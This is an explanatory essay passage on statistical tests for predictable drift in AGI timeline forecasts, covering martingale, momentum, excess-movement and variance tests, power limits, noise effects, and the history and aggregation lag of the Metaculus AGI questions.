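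Most people would use a t-test to judge whether this could be luck. The test divides the average by its standard error, which is calculated from how much the revisions vary. These revisions don't vary at all, so the t-statistic is infinite. If the raw revisions were 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.08, with no allowance for B, the t-statistic would be 17. By the textbook calculation, the chance of a value that extreme under the null would be less than one in a thousand.

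But a perfectly rational forecaster could easily produce this climb. Suppose that every six months, either news rules out AGI by 2035 and the forecast drops to zero, or no such news comes and the forecast rises by 0.07. Ignoring the small chance that AGI arrives in the meantime, the martingale rule gives the first rise a probability of 0.20/0.27, the second 0.27/0.34, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.20/0.48, or 42%, chance of completing the climb.

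The t-test goes wrong because it uses past revisions to estimate how large a revision can be. If a forecast rose all the way without a large drop, its past revisions don't include the drop that could have happened. More revisions help only if such a drop had a fair chance of occurring among them.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

A forecaster who takes several steps to absorb each piece of news may show no average drift, because good and bad news cancel out over time. The revisions will still come in runs. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if it uses all the information in past forecasts, in which case its revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. The simplest version of the test is the regression

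Δ(t+1) = a + b × Δ(t) + error

with the null hypothesis that b is zero. A positive b indicates momentum. If b is 0.4, for example, a rise of ten percentage points tends to precede a further rise of four. This is what underreaction, or moving less than the evidence warrants, would produce if the forecaster later caught up. A negative b indicates mean reversion, which would follow if the forecaster overreacted and then corrected the error.

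All the forecasts must concern the same event. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* showed that successive adjustments to such forecasts should fluctuate randomly, and applied this to about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982. A series of answers to "Will AGI arrive within ten years?" does not qualify, because each answer has a different deadline.

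The example has three pairs of successive revisions, and each pair is (0.07, 0.07). With the constant a in the regression, the slope is the sum of the products of deviations from the mean, divided by the sum of squared deviations:

b = (0 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 0) / (0² + 0² + 0²) = 0/0

The slope is undefined. Without the constant, it is

b = (3 × 0.07 × 0.07) / (3 × 0.07²) = 1

which looks like perfect momentum. The constant absorbs steady drift, and leaving it out makes drift look like momentum, so a tester should report both versions.

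The series 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 suits this test better. Its average revision is zero, but two rises precede two falls, and the slope without a constant is (0.0025 − 0.0025 + 0.0025)/0.0075, or one third. This illustrates momentum, but three pairs of consecutive revisions are very weak evidence for it.

The result depends on the interval between forecasts. Someone who takes six months to absorb news will show momentum in monthly forecasts but very little in forecasts two years apart. The standard formulas for statistical significance are valid only if revisions have the same typical size throughout, but beliefs near 0 or 1 usually move less than beliefs near 0.5. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, an ordinary correlation test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly rejected perfect Bayesians 67% of the time. Regression with standard errors that allow for changing variance reduced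 the rate to about 5%.

### Whether the current belief predicts the next revision

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a related regression for language models:

Δ(t+1) = β₀ + β₁ × p(t) + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope β₁, and the null hypothesis is that it is zero. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back from the extremes, as they would if the forecaster had overreacted earlier.

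The experiments covered six models and three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. Each model reasoned in writing, and a separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions, so a model that began at 90% would gain about three percentage points per step relative to one that began at 10%.

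The score was also somewhat related to accuracy. Among the setups that used step-by-step reasoning, those scoring near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those scoring around 0.04 did worse. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was statistically significant, so the entrenchment seems to depend on how the model reasons.

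The test can miss steady drift in AGI forecasts. In the running example, it gives a slope of exactly zero and a constant of 0.07. The Martingale Score ignores the constant, so the forecaster gets a perfect score even though every revision was the same.

A single short series also biases the test. A belief that is high compared with the rest of its own record will usually appear to fall afterward, so the slope tends to be negative even for a rational forecaster. He et al. avoided most of this problem by pooling more than a hundred questions in each setup. Anyone testing AGI forecasts would also need many separate events.

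### Movement and uncertainty

Forecasters who keep changing their minds should be learning something, and should therefore become more certain on average. Augenblick and Rabin's test compares the two. It measures movement by the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at a belief of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1:

M = Σ [p(t+1) − p(t)]²

R = p(first) × [1 − p(first)] − p(last) × [1 − p(last)]

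The null hypothesis is that movement (M) equals the reduction in uncertainty (R) on average. Excess movement is the difference, M − R. A positive value usually indicates overreaction or a tendency to forget earlier evidence, and a negative value usually indicates underreaction or a tendency to cling to an early view.

For the running example,

M = 4 × 0.07² = 0.0196

R = 0.20 × 0.80 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.1600 − 0.2496 = −0.0896

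M − R = 0.0196 + 0.0896 = 0.1092

The forecaster changed their estimate and became less certain, so excess movement is +0.11, which looks like overreaction. Critics usually accuse AGI forecasters of underreaction, since they would expect a steady climb from people who update too slowly.

Expanding the squares for a single revision shows where the positive sign comes from:

M − R = [1 − 2p(t)] × [p(t+1) − p(t)]

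Over the four revisions, the total is (0.60 + 0.46 + 0.32 + 0.18) × 0.07 = 0.1092, the same as before. Any move toward 0.5 adds to excess movement, and any move away from it subtracts. A climb from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 scores (0 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6) × 0.1 = −0.12, which looks like underreaction. Both forecasts rise steadily, but their scores have opposite signs because they start at different probabilities. The score is the same for the probability of *no* AGI by 2035, because both factors change sign.

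The test is valid despite this, because the null concerns an average over everything that could have happened. The rational forecaster whose belief either rises by 0.07 or drops to zero has five possible histories:

| History | Chance | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero from 0.20 | 26% | −0.120 |
| Drops to zero from 0.27 | 15% | −0.082 |
| Drops to zero from 0.34 | 10% | −0.035 |
| Drops to zero from 0.41 | 7% | +0.023 |
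| Reaches 0.48 | 42% | +0.109 |
| Weighted average | | 0.000 |

A tester who sees only the last history will find +0.109 and may blame the forecaster for it. With many independent questions, the drops would appear in the data and cancel the climbs.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the normal approximation only when total movement across all the data is at least 3. The example series has a total movement of 0.0196, so a tester would need about 150 independent series like it. Questions that resolve contribute much more, because the last revision moves the belief to 0 or 1. A resolved question that started at 0.20 contributes 0.16 on average, so about 19 of them would be enough.

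A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster moved too much, but only in extreme cases. If a forecast starts at 0.20, Augenblick and Rabin's bound gives a rational forecaster at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.2, which would take more than 200 revisions of ten percentage points each. No such bound exists for too little movement, because a rational belief can approach certainty in tiny steps. This test can therefore never show from one AGI forecast that the forecaster moved too little.

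Revisions from exactly 0.5 contribute nothing, whether they go up or down, so the average revision is a better test to use on the probability that AGI arrives by the old median date, which starts at 0.5.

In the simulations, the best test depended on the forecasters' error. In one set, forecasters started at the correct belief of 0.5 but gave each new signal only 85% of its proper weight. With 100 series, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time, a regression on the last revision 14%, and the average revision 8%. In another set, forecasters handled evidence correctly but started at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. The average revision detected this error 52% of the time, and the other tests did no better than chance. If AGI forecasters started out too skeptical and then updated correctly, the average revision is the test most likely to detect the error.

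### The spread of forecasts as the event nears

Long before an event, forecasters know little that distinguishes one question from another, so rational forecasts should stay close to the base rate. As evidence comes in, forecasts should spread out toward 0 and 1. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2012) builds tests from this and similar patterns. Some of these tests need no outcome data.

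For a set of questions that all have forecasts at the same two horizons, the variance across questions obeys

Var[p(t+1)] = Var[p(t)] + Var[Δ(t+1)] + 2 × Cov[p(t), Δ(t+1)]

The covariance is zero for rational forecasts, which leaves

Var[p(t+1)] ≥ Var[p(t)]

The null hypothesis is that the variance of the forecasts stays the same or grows as the events approach. A significant fall violates this and suggests that the early forecasts were noisy or too extreme. For example, if forecasts on 50 questions have a standard deviation of 0.25 a year ahead and 0.20 a month ahead, their variance fell from 0.0625 to 0.04, though a tester would still need to check whether chance could explain the drop.

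Sluggish forecasters pass this test easily, because if they move too little at first and catch up later, the covariance is positive and the variance grows even faster than it should. The test also needs many events, and AGI is only one. Someone could run it on a large set of questions about AI benchmarks or revenue, but the result would apply to AGI only if people forecast AGI the same way.

A single forecaster's uncertainty about an arrival date should shrink on average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected squared movement of the mean date equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's date distribution. Suppose the distribution has a standard deviation of 30 years, and the forecaster expects the next revision to move the mean ten years earlier or later. The variance should then fall from 900 to 800 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28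 years.

This test needs the spread of the forecast or some limit on the possible dates, as well as the mean dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of mean dates, however erratic, can be very likely for a rational forecaster who sees a small chance of a huge move in the opposite direction. If the forecaster publishes only mean dates, the test can't reject even a series that swings between 2035 and 2045 every year.

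### What noise does

People often give two different answers when asked for the same probability twice in one afternoon. This noise makes a rational forecaster look irrational, because a lower answer will usually follow one that happens to be too high.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the effect for two of the tests. Suppose each recorded forecast equals the true belief plus an independent error with variance σ². For a rational agent, the Martingale Score then tends toward

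−σ² / [Var(true belief) + σ²]

and excess movement rises by 2σ² per revision. Both errors look like overreaction.

Akke and colleagues confirmed this with 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent. The uncorrected Martingale Score was −0.035 and excess movement was +0.024, both clearly different from zero. After corrections, they were +0.002 and −0.001, and neither was clearly different from zero. They then tested five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. Even after the corrections, the models overreacted to new data. An earlier study by He and colleagues found entrenchment, but its models received no new data while they reasoned.

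The correction for the Martingale Score uses the forecast from one step earlier, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the current revision:

corrected score = Cov[Δ(t+1), p(t−1)] / Cov[p(t), p(t−1)]

The correction for excess movement estimates the noise from how often successive revisions reverse each other, and subtracts it. This can remove too much, because a forecaster who overreacts to each piece of news and corrects the error in the next revision leaves the same pattern as noise. Augenblick and Rabin also question whether a tester should remove all the noise, since a forecaster whose actual beliefs fluctuate at random isn't rational.

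Noise has a strong effect on Nordhaus's regression too. Each error raises one revision and lowers the next by the same amount, so for a rational forecaster the expected slope is roughly

b = −σ² / (V + 2σ²)

where V is the variance of the genuine revisions. V grows with the gap between forecasts, but the noise does not. Suppose genuine news moves a forecast by about three percentage points a month, and each answer also has a random error of about three points:

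| Forecasts used | Expected slope for a rational forecaster |
|---|---|
| One a month | −0.33 |
| One every four months | −0.17 |
| One a year | −0.07 |
| The average of nine independent answers each month | −0.09 |

Longer gaps reduce the false mean reversion but leave fewer revisions to test. Averaging answers given at the same moment also reduces it, without losing revisions. Averaging a forecaster's daily values over each month, however, creates false momentum. News in the middle of a month affects only some of the daily values in that month's average but all of those in the next, so successive monthly changes have a correlation of about 0.25 even if the daily forecasts are perfect.

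Ordinary noise pushes the slope down, so momentum in a series of single answers is probably stronger than it looks, and apparent mean reversion may come entirely from noise.

### Results from large data sets

Economic forecasts often show momentum. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. The tests probably weren't fully independent, since many forecasters follow the same news, but chance alone is unlikely to explain that result.

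Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. For noise alone to produce this excess, a forecaster whose true belief was 50% would have had to give answers spanning almost 50 percentage points. Forecasters with high excess movement in the first half of a year usually had it in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.71 among the more active ones.

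Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in a US survey of people's expected wages. Movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, and simulations suggested that measurement error was unlikely to be the only cause.

Baseball and betting data came much closer to the benchmark. On the statistics website Fangraphs, which updates each team's chance of winning after every play, movement was 7% too low across 11,753 games. Its algorithm looks up how often teams in the same situation have won, so its probabilities are well calibrated. But it can use a fact at one point in a game and ignore it later, an error that the calibration check Lewis preferred would miss. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement was 4.6% too high, and the excess fell to 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, which add noise to the price.

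But Betfair bettors overreacted early in games and underreacted later, which the average conceals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) traced this pattern to the strength of the evidence. In the simplest part of its experiment, 500 people started from a 50% belief and saw one signal, whose accuracy they knew. The signals came in 16 strengths. People overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right at least two thirds of the time, with the switch at about 64%. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

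With signal strength in log-odds, the curve that fitted the answers was

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Someone who should move from 50% to 55% therefore moves to about 56.5%, and someone who should move to 90% moves only to about 83%. The first error is small, but it can add up over many pieces of weak news.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in more than five million sports bets and four million option prices on the US stock market. There was too much movement far from the outcome, when a day's news usually reveals little, and too little movement close to it. Confidence may also matter. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, then gave them a clue about the color of one square. Those who had longer to look were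 more confident in their first estimate and gave the clue less weight.

If AGI forecasters behave like the people in these studies, they should overreact to the steady flow of minor AI news and underreact to rare, decisive results. These errors could offset each other and leave an average close to zero if a tester pools all the revisions, so it is better to sort the revisions by the strength of the news first, using a rule that does not depend on how far the forecasts moved.

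## How much one short history of forecasts can prove

A test may fail to find drift because the forecasters were rational, or because the record was too short to reveal their errors. To judge the second possibility, a tester calculates the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting drift of a given size if it exists. A test that uses a record of AGI forecasts starting in 2020 has very little power.

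### Thirty-one years of quarterly revisions

Suppose a forecaster revises a median date every quarter. After the tester subtracts the benchmark for a quarter without AGI, the revisions have a standard deviation of two years. The forecaster is also biased, so the date moves half a year earlier per quarter on average. The average of n revisions has a standard error of 2/√n years. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true drift must be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 so that four samples in five get past it. The number of quarters needed is therefore

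n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 125

which is about 31 years.

| Length of record | Expected total drift | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 years | 23% |
| 10 years | 20 years | 35% |
| 20 years | 40 years | 61% |
| 31 years | 62 years | 80% |

This is a very large bias. Each year the forecast date moves two years earlier while the present moves one year later, so a median that started 50 years away would reach the present in about 17 years, long before the tester had enough data.

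Low power also makes positive results misleading. In a six-year record, the estimated drift must be at least 0.8 years per quarter to be significant. If the true drift is 0.5, every significant estimate in the right direction will overstate it by at least 60%.

How much data the test needs depends heavily on how much the forecast usually moves. It would need about eight years of data if quarterly changes had a standard deviation of one year, and about 125 years if the standard deviation were four years.

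### What daily readings can and can't add

Using Metaculus's daily values would give a tester thousands of revisions instead of 24, but it would not improve the drift estimate. The estimated drift per year is the sum of the revisions divided by the length of the record, and that sum is just the last forecast minus the first, because the readings in between cancel out.

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved the same thing about stock returns. The variance of the estimated average return is σ²/T, where σ² is the variance per year and T is the number of years, so more readings within the same period don't make the estimate more precise. Between 1926 and 1978, US stocks averaged 8.15 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, with an annual standard deviation of 20.4%. Even after 52 years, the standard error was 2.8 percentage points, which gives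 a 95% range from about 3% to 14%.

Momentum is different, because every pair of successive revisions provides new information about it. The standard error of the regression slope is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of revisions. For a six-year record of the same forecaster:

| Readings | Standard error of drift, in years per year | Smallest momentum slope with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
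| Quarterly | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Monthly | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| Weekly | 1.6 | 0.16 |

These gains have limits. Merton warned that a stock index uses the last trade in each stock, which may be hours old, so some of today's news enters the index tomorrow. This makes successive daily changes in the index positively correlated, even though no trader could have exploited the correlation. Old forecasts in an average can have the same effect.

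Recording forecasts more often also does little to help detect slow reversals. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller compared random walks with series that tend to return to a fixed level. They found that a test's power to tell the two apart often depended more on the length of the record than on the number of observations. If a burst of hype takes three years to fade, a six-year record has room for only two such episodes, however often the forecast is recorded. A test is therefore much more likely to detect that forecasters take a few weeks to absorb news than that they were too excited for several years.

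### Why a rational learner looks predictable in hindsight

Some problems would remain even with more data. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a forecaster gives "fast" a probability of 0.30. Each year brings one sign, either good (favoring "fast") or bad (favoring "slow"). The probability of a good sign is 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow, so the forecaster gives a good sign a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A good sign raises the forecaster's probability of "fast" to 0.21/0.42, or 0.50, and a bad one lowers it to 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16.

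| | Chance of a good sign | Average belief after one year |
|---|---|---|
| As the forecaster sees it | 42% | 0.30 |
| If the world is fast | 70% | 0.40 |
| If the world is slow | 30% | 0.26 |

The forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. But if the world is fast, 70% of the moves are upward, and three good signs in a row raise the forecaster's probability of a fast world to 0.50, then 0.70, then 0.845. At the start, the forecaster would have given that run a 12% chance, but its chance in a fast world is 34%.

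Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that this always happens. If a hypothesis is true and a rational forecaster gives it probability p, the average belief after the next piece of evidence is

p × [1 + Σ (ρ − λ)² / λ]

where ρ is the chance of each possible sign if the hypothesis is true, and λ is the chance that the forecaster gave to that sign. The squares can't be negative, so the belief rises on average unless the evidence is worthless. Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians about this result. None knew it, though none found it surprising, and some keen Bayesians complained that it was an unnatural thing to ask. They had a point, because the average assumes knowledge that the forecaster doesn't have. Anyone who looks back at a period of fast progress is making the same assumption.

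Financial economists have run into this problem with stock prices. Lewellen and Shanken's *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* models investors who estimate a company's average dividend from its past dividends. If early dividends happen to be high, investors pay too much, and the price tends to fall as they learn more. A researcher with the whole record finds that high prices predict low returns. The investors know that this pattern will appear, but they can't use it, because they don't know whether past dividends were above or below the true average. In *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (2021), investors have to learn how a large number of company characteristics affect cash flows. Standard tests on past data usually reject the claim that returns were unpredictable, even though the investors are fully rational.

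Such learning can take decades. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated Bayesian forecasters who started out in 1951 believing that interest rates probably didn't stay far from their usual level for long. That was reasonable after a long history of gold and silver standards, but rates then rose for decades and fell for decades. The simulated forecasters failed the standard rationality tests in the same ways as professional forecasters. In further simulations where the truth was known, forecasters who initially expected too little persistence in interest rates seemed to underreact, and those who expected too much seemed to overreact. After 70 years of learning, they were still far from the truth. Farmer and colleagues add that people learn much faster when a pattern repeats often, as the weather does, but AGI forecasters have no earlier arrivals of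 AGI to learn from.

The forecasters of 2020 may still have been unreasonable. If public evidence in the example justified a starting belief of 0.60, then 0.30 was a mistake, and it would produce a similar climb. A tester can't tell the two cases apart from the later revisions alone, and has to argue about what people should have believed at the start. Forecasts that were updated too slowly would also climb, but in smaller steps than the signs justified, so detecting them requires a measure of how strong each sign was.

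Someone who predicted the climb may also have done so only because they started with a different belief. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) consider two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, who know that they disagree. Under fairly general conditions, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. In the two-world example, if Anne gives "fast" 0.90 and Bob gives it 0.30, Anne expects Bob's belief to rise to 0.38 after one sign, and Bob expects Anne's to fall to 0.86. Neither has private information or has made an error in updating. Yudkowsky expected Metaculus to move toward shorter timelines, as anyone with shorter timelines than Metaculus should have, while someone with longer timelines should have expected the opposite.

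### A hundred forecasters in one world

If one series is too short, a tester might collect a hundred. But AGI forecasters mostly respond to the same news. METR's measurements of task length, for example, influenced both Greenblatt's forecasts and Kokotajlo's. If the revisions of N forecasters have an average correlation of r with one another, they contain as much information about drift as

N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

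independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two, and even an unlimited number would never be worth more than two. The 31 years in the power calculation would shrink to about 16.

A tester who ignores this correlation will find drift far too often. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, tested a panel of professional forecasters and, unlike most earlier studies, did not reject rationality. One reason was that their standard errors allowed different people's forecast errors to be correlated. *Augmented information rigidity test* uses a model in which a common factor affects every forecaster, but to different degrees.

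A simpler method is to resample whole dates. Eva and Winkler (2023) did this for economic surveys in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*. They drew dates at random and then drew forecasters within each date, so people who faced the same surprise stayed together. For a quarterly record of AGI forecasts, this leaves about 24 dates to draw from, however many forecasters there are.

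Even forecasters with completely separate evidence would not provide separate tests. Suppose a hundred rational forecasters each start at 0.30 in a fast world, and each sees a different sign. About 70 will move up to 0.50 and 30 will move down to 0.16. The average revision is +0.10 with a standard error of 0.016, so the t-statistic is about 6, which would look like overwhelming evidence of drift even though none of the forecasters made a mistake.

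A better standard error can't fix this, because all one hundred are in the same world, one where AI progresses quickly. The tester needs questions with different answers, so that some probabilities rise toward the truth and others fall toward it. Augenblick and Rabin used 291 geopolitical events. Forecasts of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040 all concern a single event, and forecasts of AI benchmarks also depend on how fast AI progresses.

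### Series that become famous because they moved

People pay attention to AGI forecasts partly because the dates changed so much. Suppose a website has 20 unrelated forecasts of when some technology will arrive, none of which has any drift. If quarterly revisions have a standard deviation of two years, then over six years the forecast that shortens the most will move about 18 years earlier on average. A journalist who tests that forecast has about a 40% chance of finding significant drift toward earlier dates, compared with 2.5% for a series chosen in advance. A fair test would compare it with the largest move expected among 20 series without drift, but nobody knows how many series to use in the same test for AGI forecasts.

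The result also depends on the start date the tester chooses. The Metaculus median, for example, moved much earlier after 2020 but moved later between February 2025 and February 2026. A tester who chooses the start date after seeing the series can usually start from a high point. If the forecast is a random walk with many small steps, choosing the date this way doubles the chance of finding a fall of at least a given size, compared with fixing the date in advance.

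The choice of start date matters even in much longer records. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) tests whether revisions to professional forecasts of US inflation predict later forecast errors. With data from 1970 to 2019, the slope was 1.01 and significant (p = 0.03), which looks like strong underreaction. With data from 1983 onward, it was 0.11 and not significant (p = 0.62). The current inflation rate, by contrast, was a significant predictor of the errors only with the later start.

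Someone who tries four tests, three deadlines and three start dates has 36 chances to get a significant result. If the results were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level by chance 84% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the tester still has to report all 36.

### The stall that did not happen

In the early 1970s, Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate with the dollar, yet traders kept pricing pesos for future delivery below that rate. The traders looked wrong every year until 1976, when Mexico let the peso float and it lost almost half its value. Economists call this the peso problem. Karen Lewis (1991) explains that when traders expect a sudden change that does not come for some time, their forecast errors look systematic in small samples. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) makes the same point about stock prices, which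 can look flawed because they allow for extreme outcomes that haven't occurred.

AGI forecasters may have allowed for a long stall that never came. Suppose a forecaster's mean date moves three years earlier every year for six years, with no stall. A rational forecaster can't expect the mean date to move, so the possible revisions must average zero. If a stall has a chance q of appearing each year, its appearance must move the date 3 × (1 − q)/q years later.

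| Chance of a stall each year | How far it must move the mean date | Chance of no stall in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 years later | 74% |
| 10% | 27 years later | 53% |
| 20% | 12 years later | 26% |

In the middle row, a rational forecaster is more likely than not to move the date earlier every year. A tester would have to wait 28 years for a 95% chance of seeing even one stall.

People can use this explanation to excuse almost anything if they invent the stall afterward, so the tester should check what forecasters wrote at the time. A published distribution with a long right tail shows that the forecaster took a long delay seriously, but it doesn't show how soon they expected to find out about it, and the calculation depends on that.

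Forecasts of the probability of AGI by a fixed year have a similar problem. If a rational forecaster's probability either rises or drops to zero at each step, it has a p/q chance of climbing from p to q. A test that wrongly rejects any rational forecaster at most 5% of the time therefore can't reject a steady climb unless the probability has risen at least twentyfold, for example from 2% to 40%.

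For a stronger test, the tester has to assume a limit on how low the forecast could have fallen. A stall in progress would probably not make AGI by 2040 impossible. If it would leave the probability at c, the chance of a climb from p to q is (p − c)/(q − c). For a climb from 10% to 50%, a floor of 5% reduces the chance from 20% to 11%.

Hajdini and Kurmann suggest a more general method. The tester builds a model that includes the possible sudden changes, simulates many histories with rational forecasters, and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. When they applied this method to the US economy, it did not decisively reject rationality, although the simulated forecasts differed from the real ones in other ways. An AGI tester could simulate a forecaster's published scenarios in the same way, but would have to make up many of the probabilities.

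### A checklist for claims of predictable drift

1. The claim should state what a rational forecaster would have done. "The date kept getting earlier" is not a benchmark. For a median, the benchmark has to allow for the passage of time and for skew. A claim that there was *no* drift also needs a power calculation.

2. The tester should have chosen the series, start date, deadline and test before looking at the revisions. For a famous series it is too late to do this with past data, but anyone can publish a test today and apply it to the next three years.

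3. The standard errors should treat forecasts from the same date as related. If a claim rests on a hundred forecasters and six years of data, the reader should ask what happens when the tester resamples dates. The reader should also ask whether the forecasts cover events with different outcomes.

4. A rule estimated from early revisions should predict later ones better than the rational benchmark does. Eva and Winkler argue that a regression on the full record uses future data that the forecasters did not have. They tested only series with at least 80 periods, or 20 years of quarterly data, which is far more than a record that starts in 2020 can offer. Out-of-sample tests also have less power if the bias is stable. And passing one does not prove that forecasters were irrational: in Lewellen and Shanken's model, a trader who holds the stock only when its average past dividend is below a fixed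 cutoff makes excess profits on average, even though every investor is rational.

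## Testing the Metaculus AGI forecasts

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and people who cite "the Metaculus forecast" can mean either. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each requires a single system that can do four things. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes both lists, which come to this:

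| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge | Scores 90% on a hard test of what pronouns refer to | Averages 90% on a question set covering many academic fields |
| Problem solving | Beats 75% of students on the SAT math section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
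| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges know how to ask questions that expose a machine. The general question once also required a score of at least 75% in every academic field, but by February 2026 it set a minimum only for the average score, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. This change made the event slightly easier to achieve, a small departure from the tests' assumption that the event stays fixed.

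In both questions, forecasters predict the date of a public announcement. A system that a company keeps secret does not count, as Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

### How old forecasts slow the published date

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. On a date question, it uses these weights to average the users' probability distributions. The headline date is the median of the averaged distribution.

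The weights strongly favor recent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, about the number on the general question, the newest 60 have half the total weight and the newest 190 have 90%. But the published date can still lag well behind what people think. Suppose all 1,900 agree on a date, and then a piece of news convinces them all on the same day that AGI will arrive three years earlier than they thought. If only ten of them revise their forecasts each week, the new forecasts have 11% of the weight after one week, 30% after three, 51% after six and 90% after 19. The published date would move earlier for months, and a regression of each revision on the last one would show momentum that comes only from the delay in entering forecasts.

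The real lag depends on how often people revise their forecasts, which the headline figures don't show. The weak question gained only 11 forecasters between the July and August 2025 copies of its page. If the only new forecasts came from people joining at that rate, replacing half the weight would take about five months.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, but by default only after 10% of a question's lifetime. Both questions stay open until about 2200, so a forecast from 2020 would remain until about 2038.

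In October 2026, the Metaculus community forecast for the weak question had a median of 3 September 2027 and a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, so it gave a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some forecasters probably hadn't updated, and others may have thought a system had already met the criteria and expected Metaculus to recognize it later. If the probability on past dates is just out of date and is removed, the new median is the 62.5th percentile of the published forecast, which falls in the second half of 2028. The published median would then be about a year too early.

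### The medians since 2020

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| Later in 2020 | 2032 (November) | about 2070 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
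| January 2025 | | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| End of January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

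The weak question's forecast fell during 2020 and then rose through 2021. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the starting figure of 2050 and the medians for spring 2022 and mid-2023. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recalled the 2032 figure from November 2020 and asked why forecasters had longer timelines in April 2022, even after the sudden drop, than a year and a half earlier.

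Nobody has a good explanation for the rise. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* saw no obvious reason for timelines to lengthen, because research in 2021 had supported the view that larger models would keep getting better. The commenter also couldn't explain why the turning point came around December 2021, since the most impressive models, such as PaLM and Gato, came out months later.

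Then both medians fell sharply. The general median dropped 21 years between spring and July 2022, rose seven by September, and fell about ten more by March 2023. The July and September figures come from the comments on Jotto999's essay. By December 2022 the weak median had reached October 2027, the date in the title of the blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

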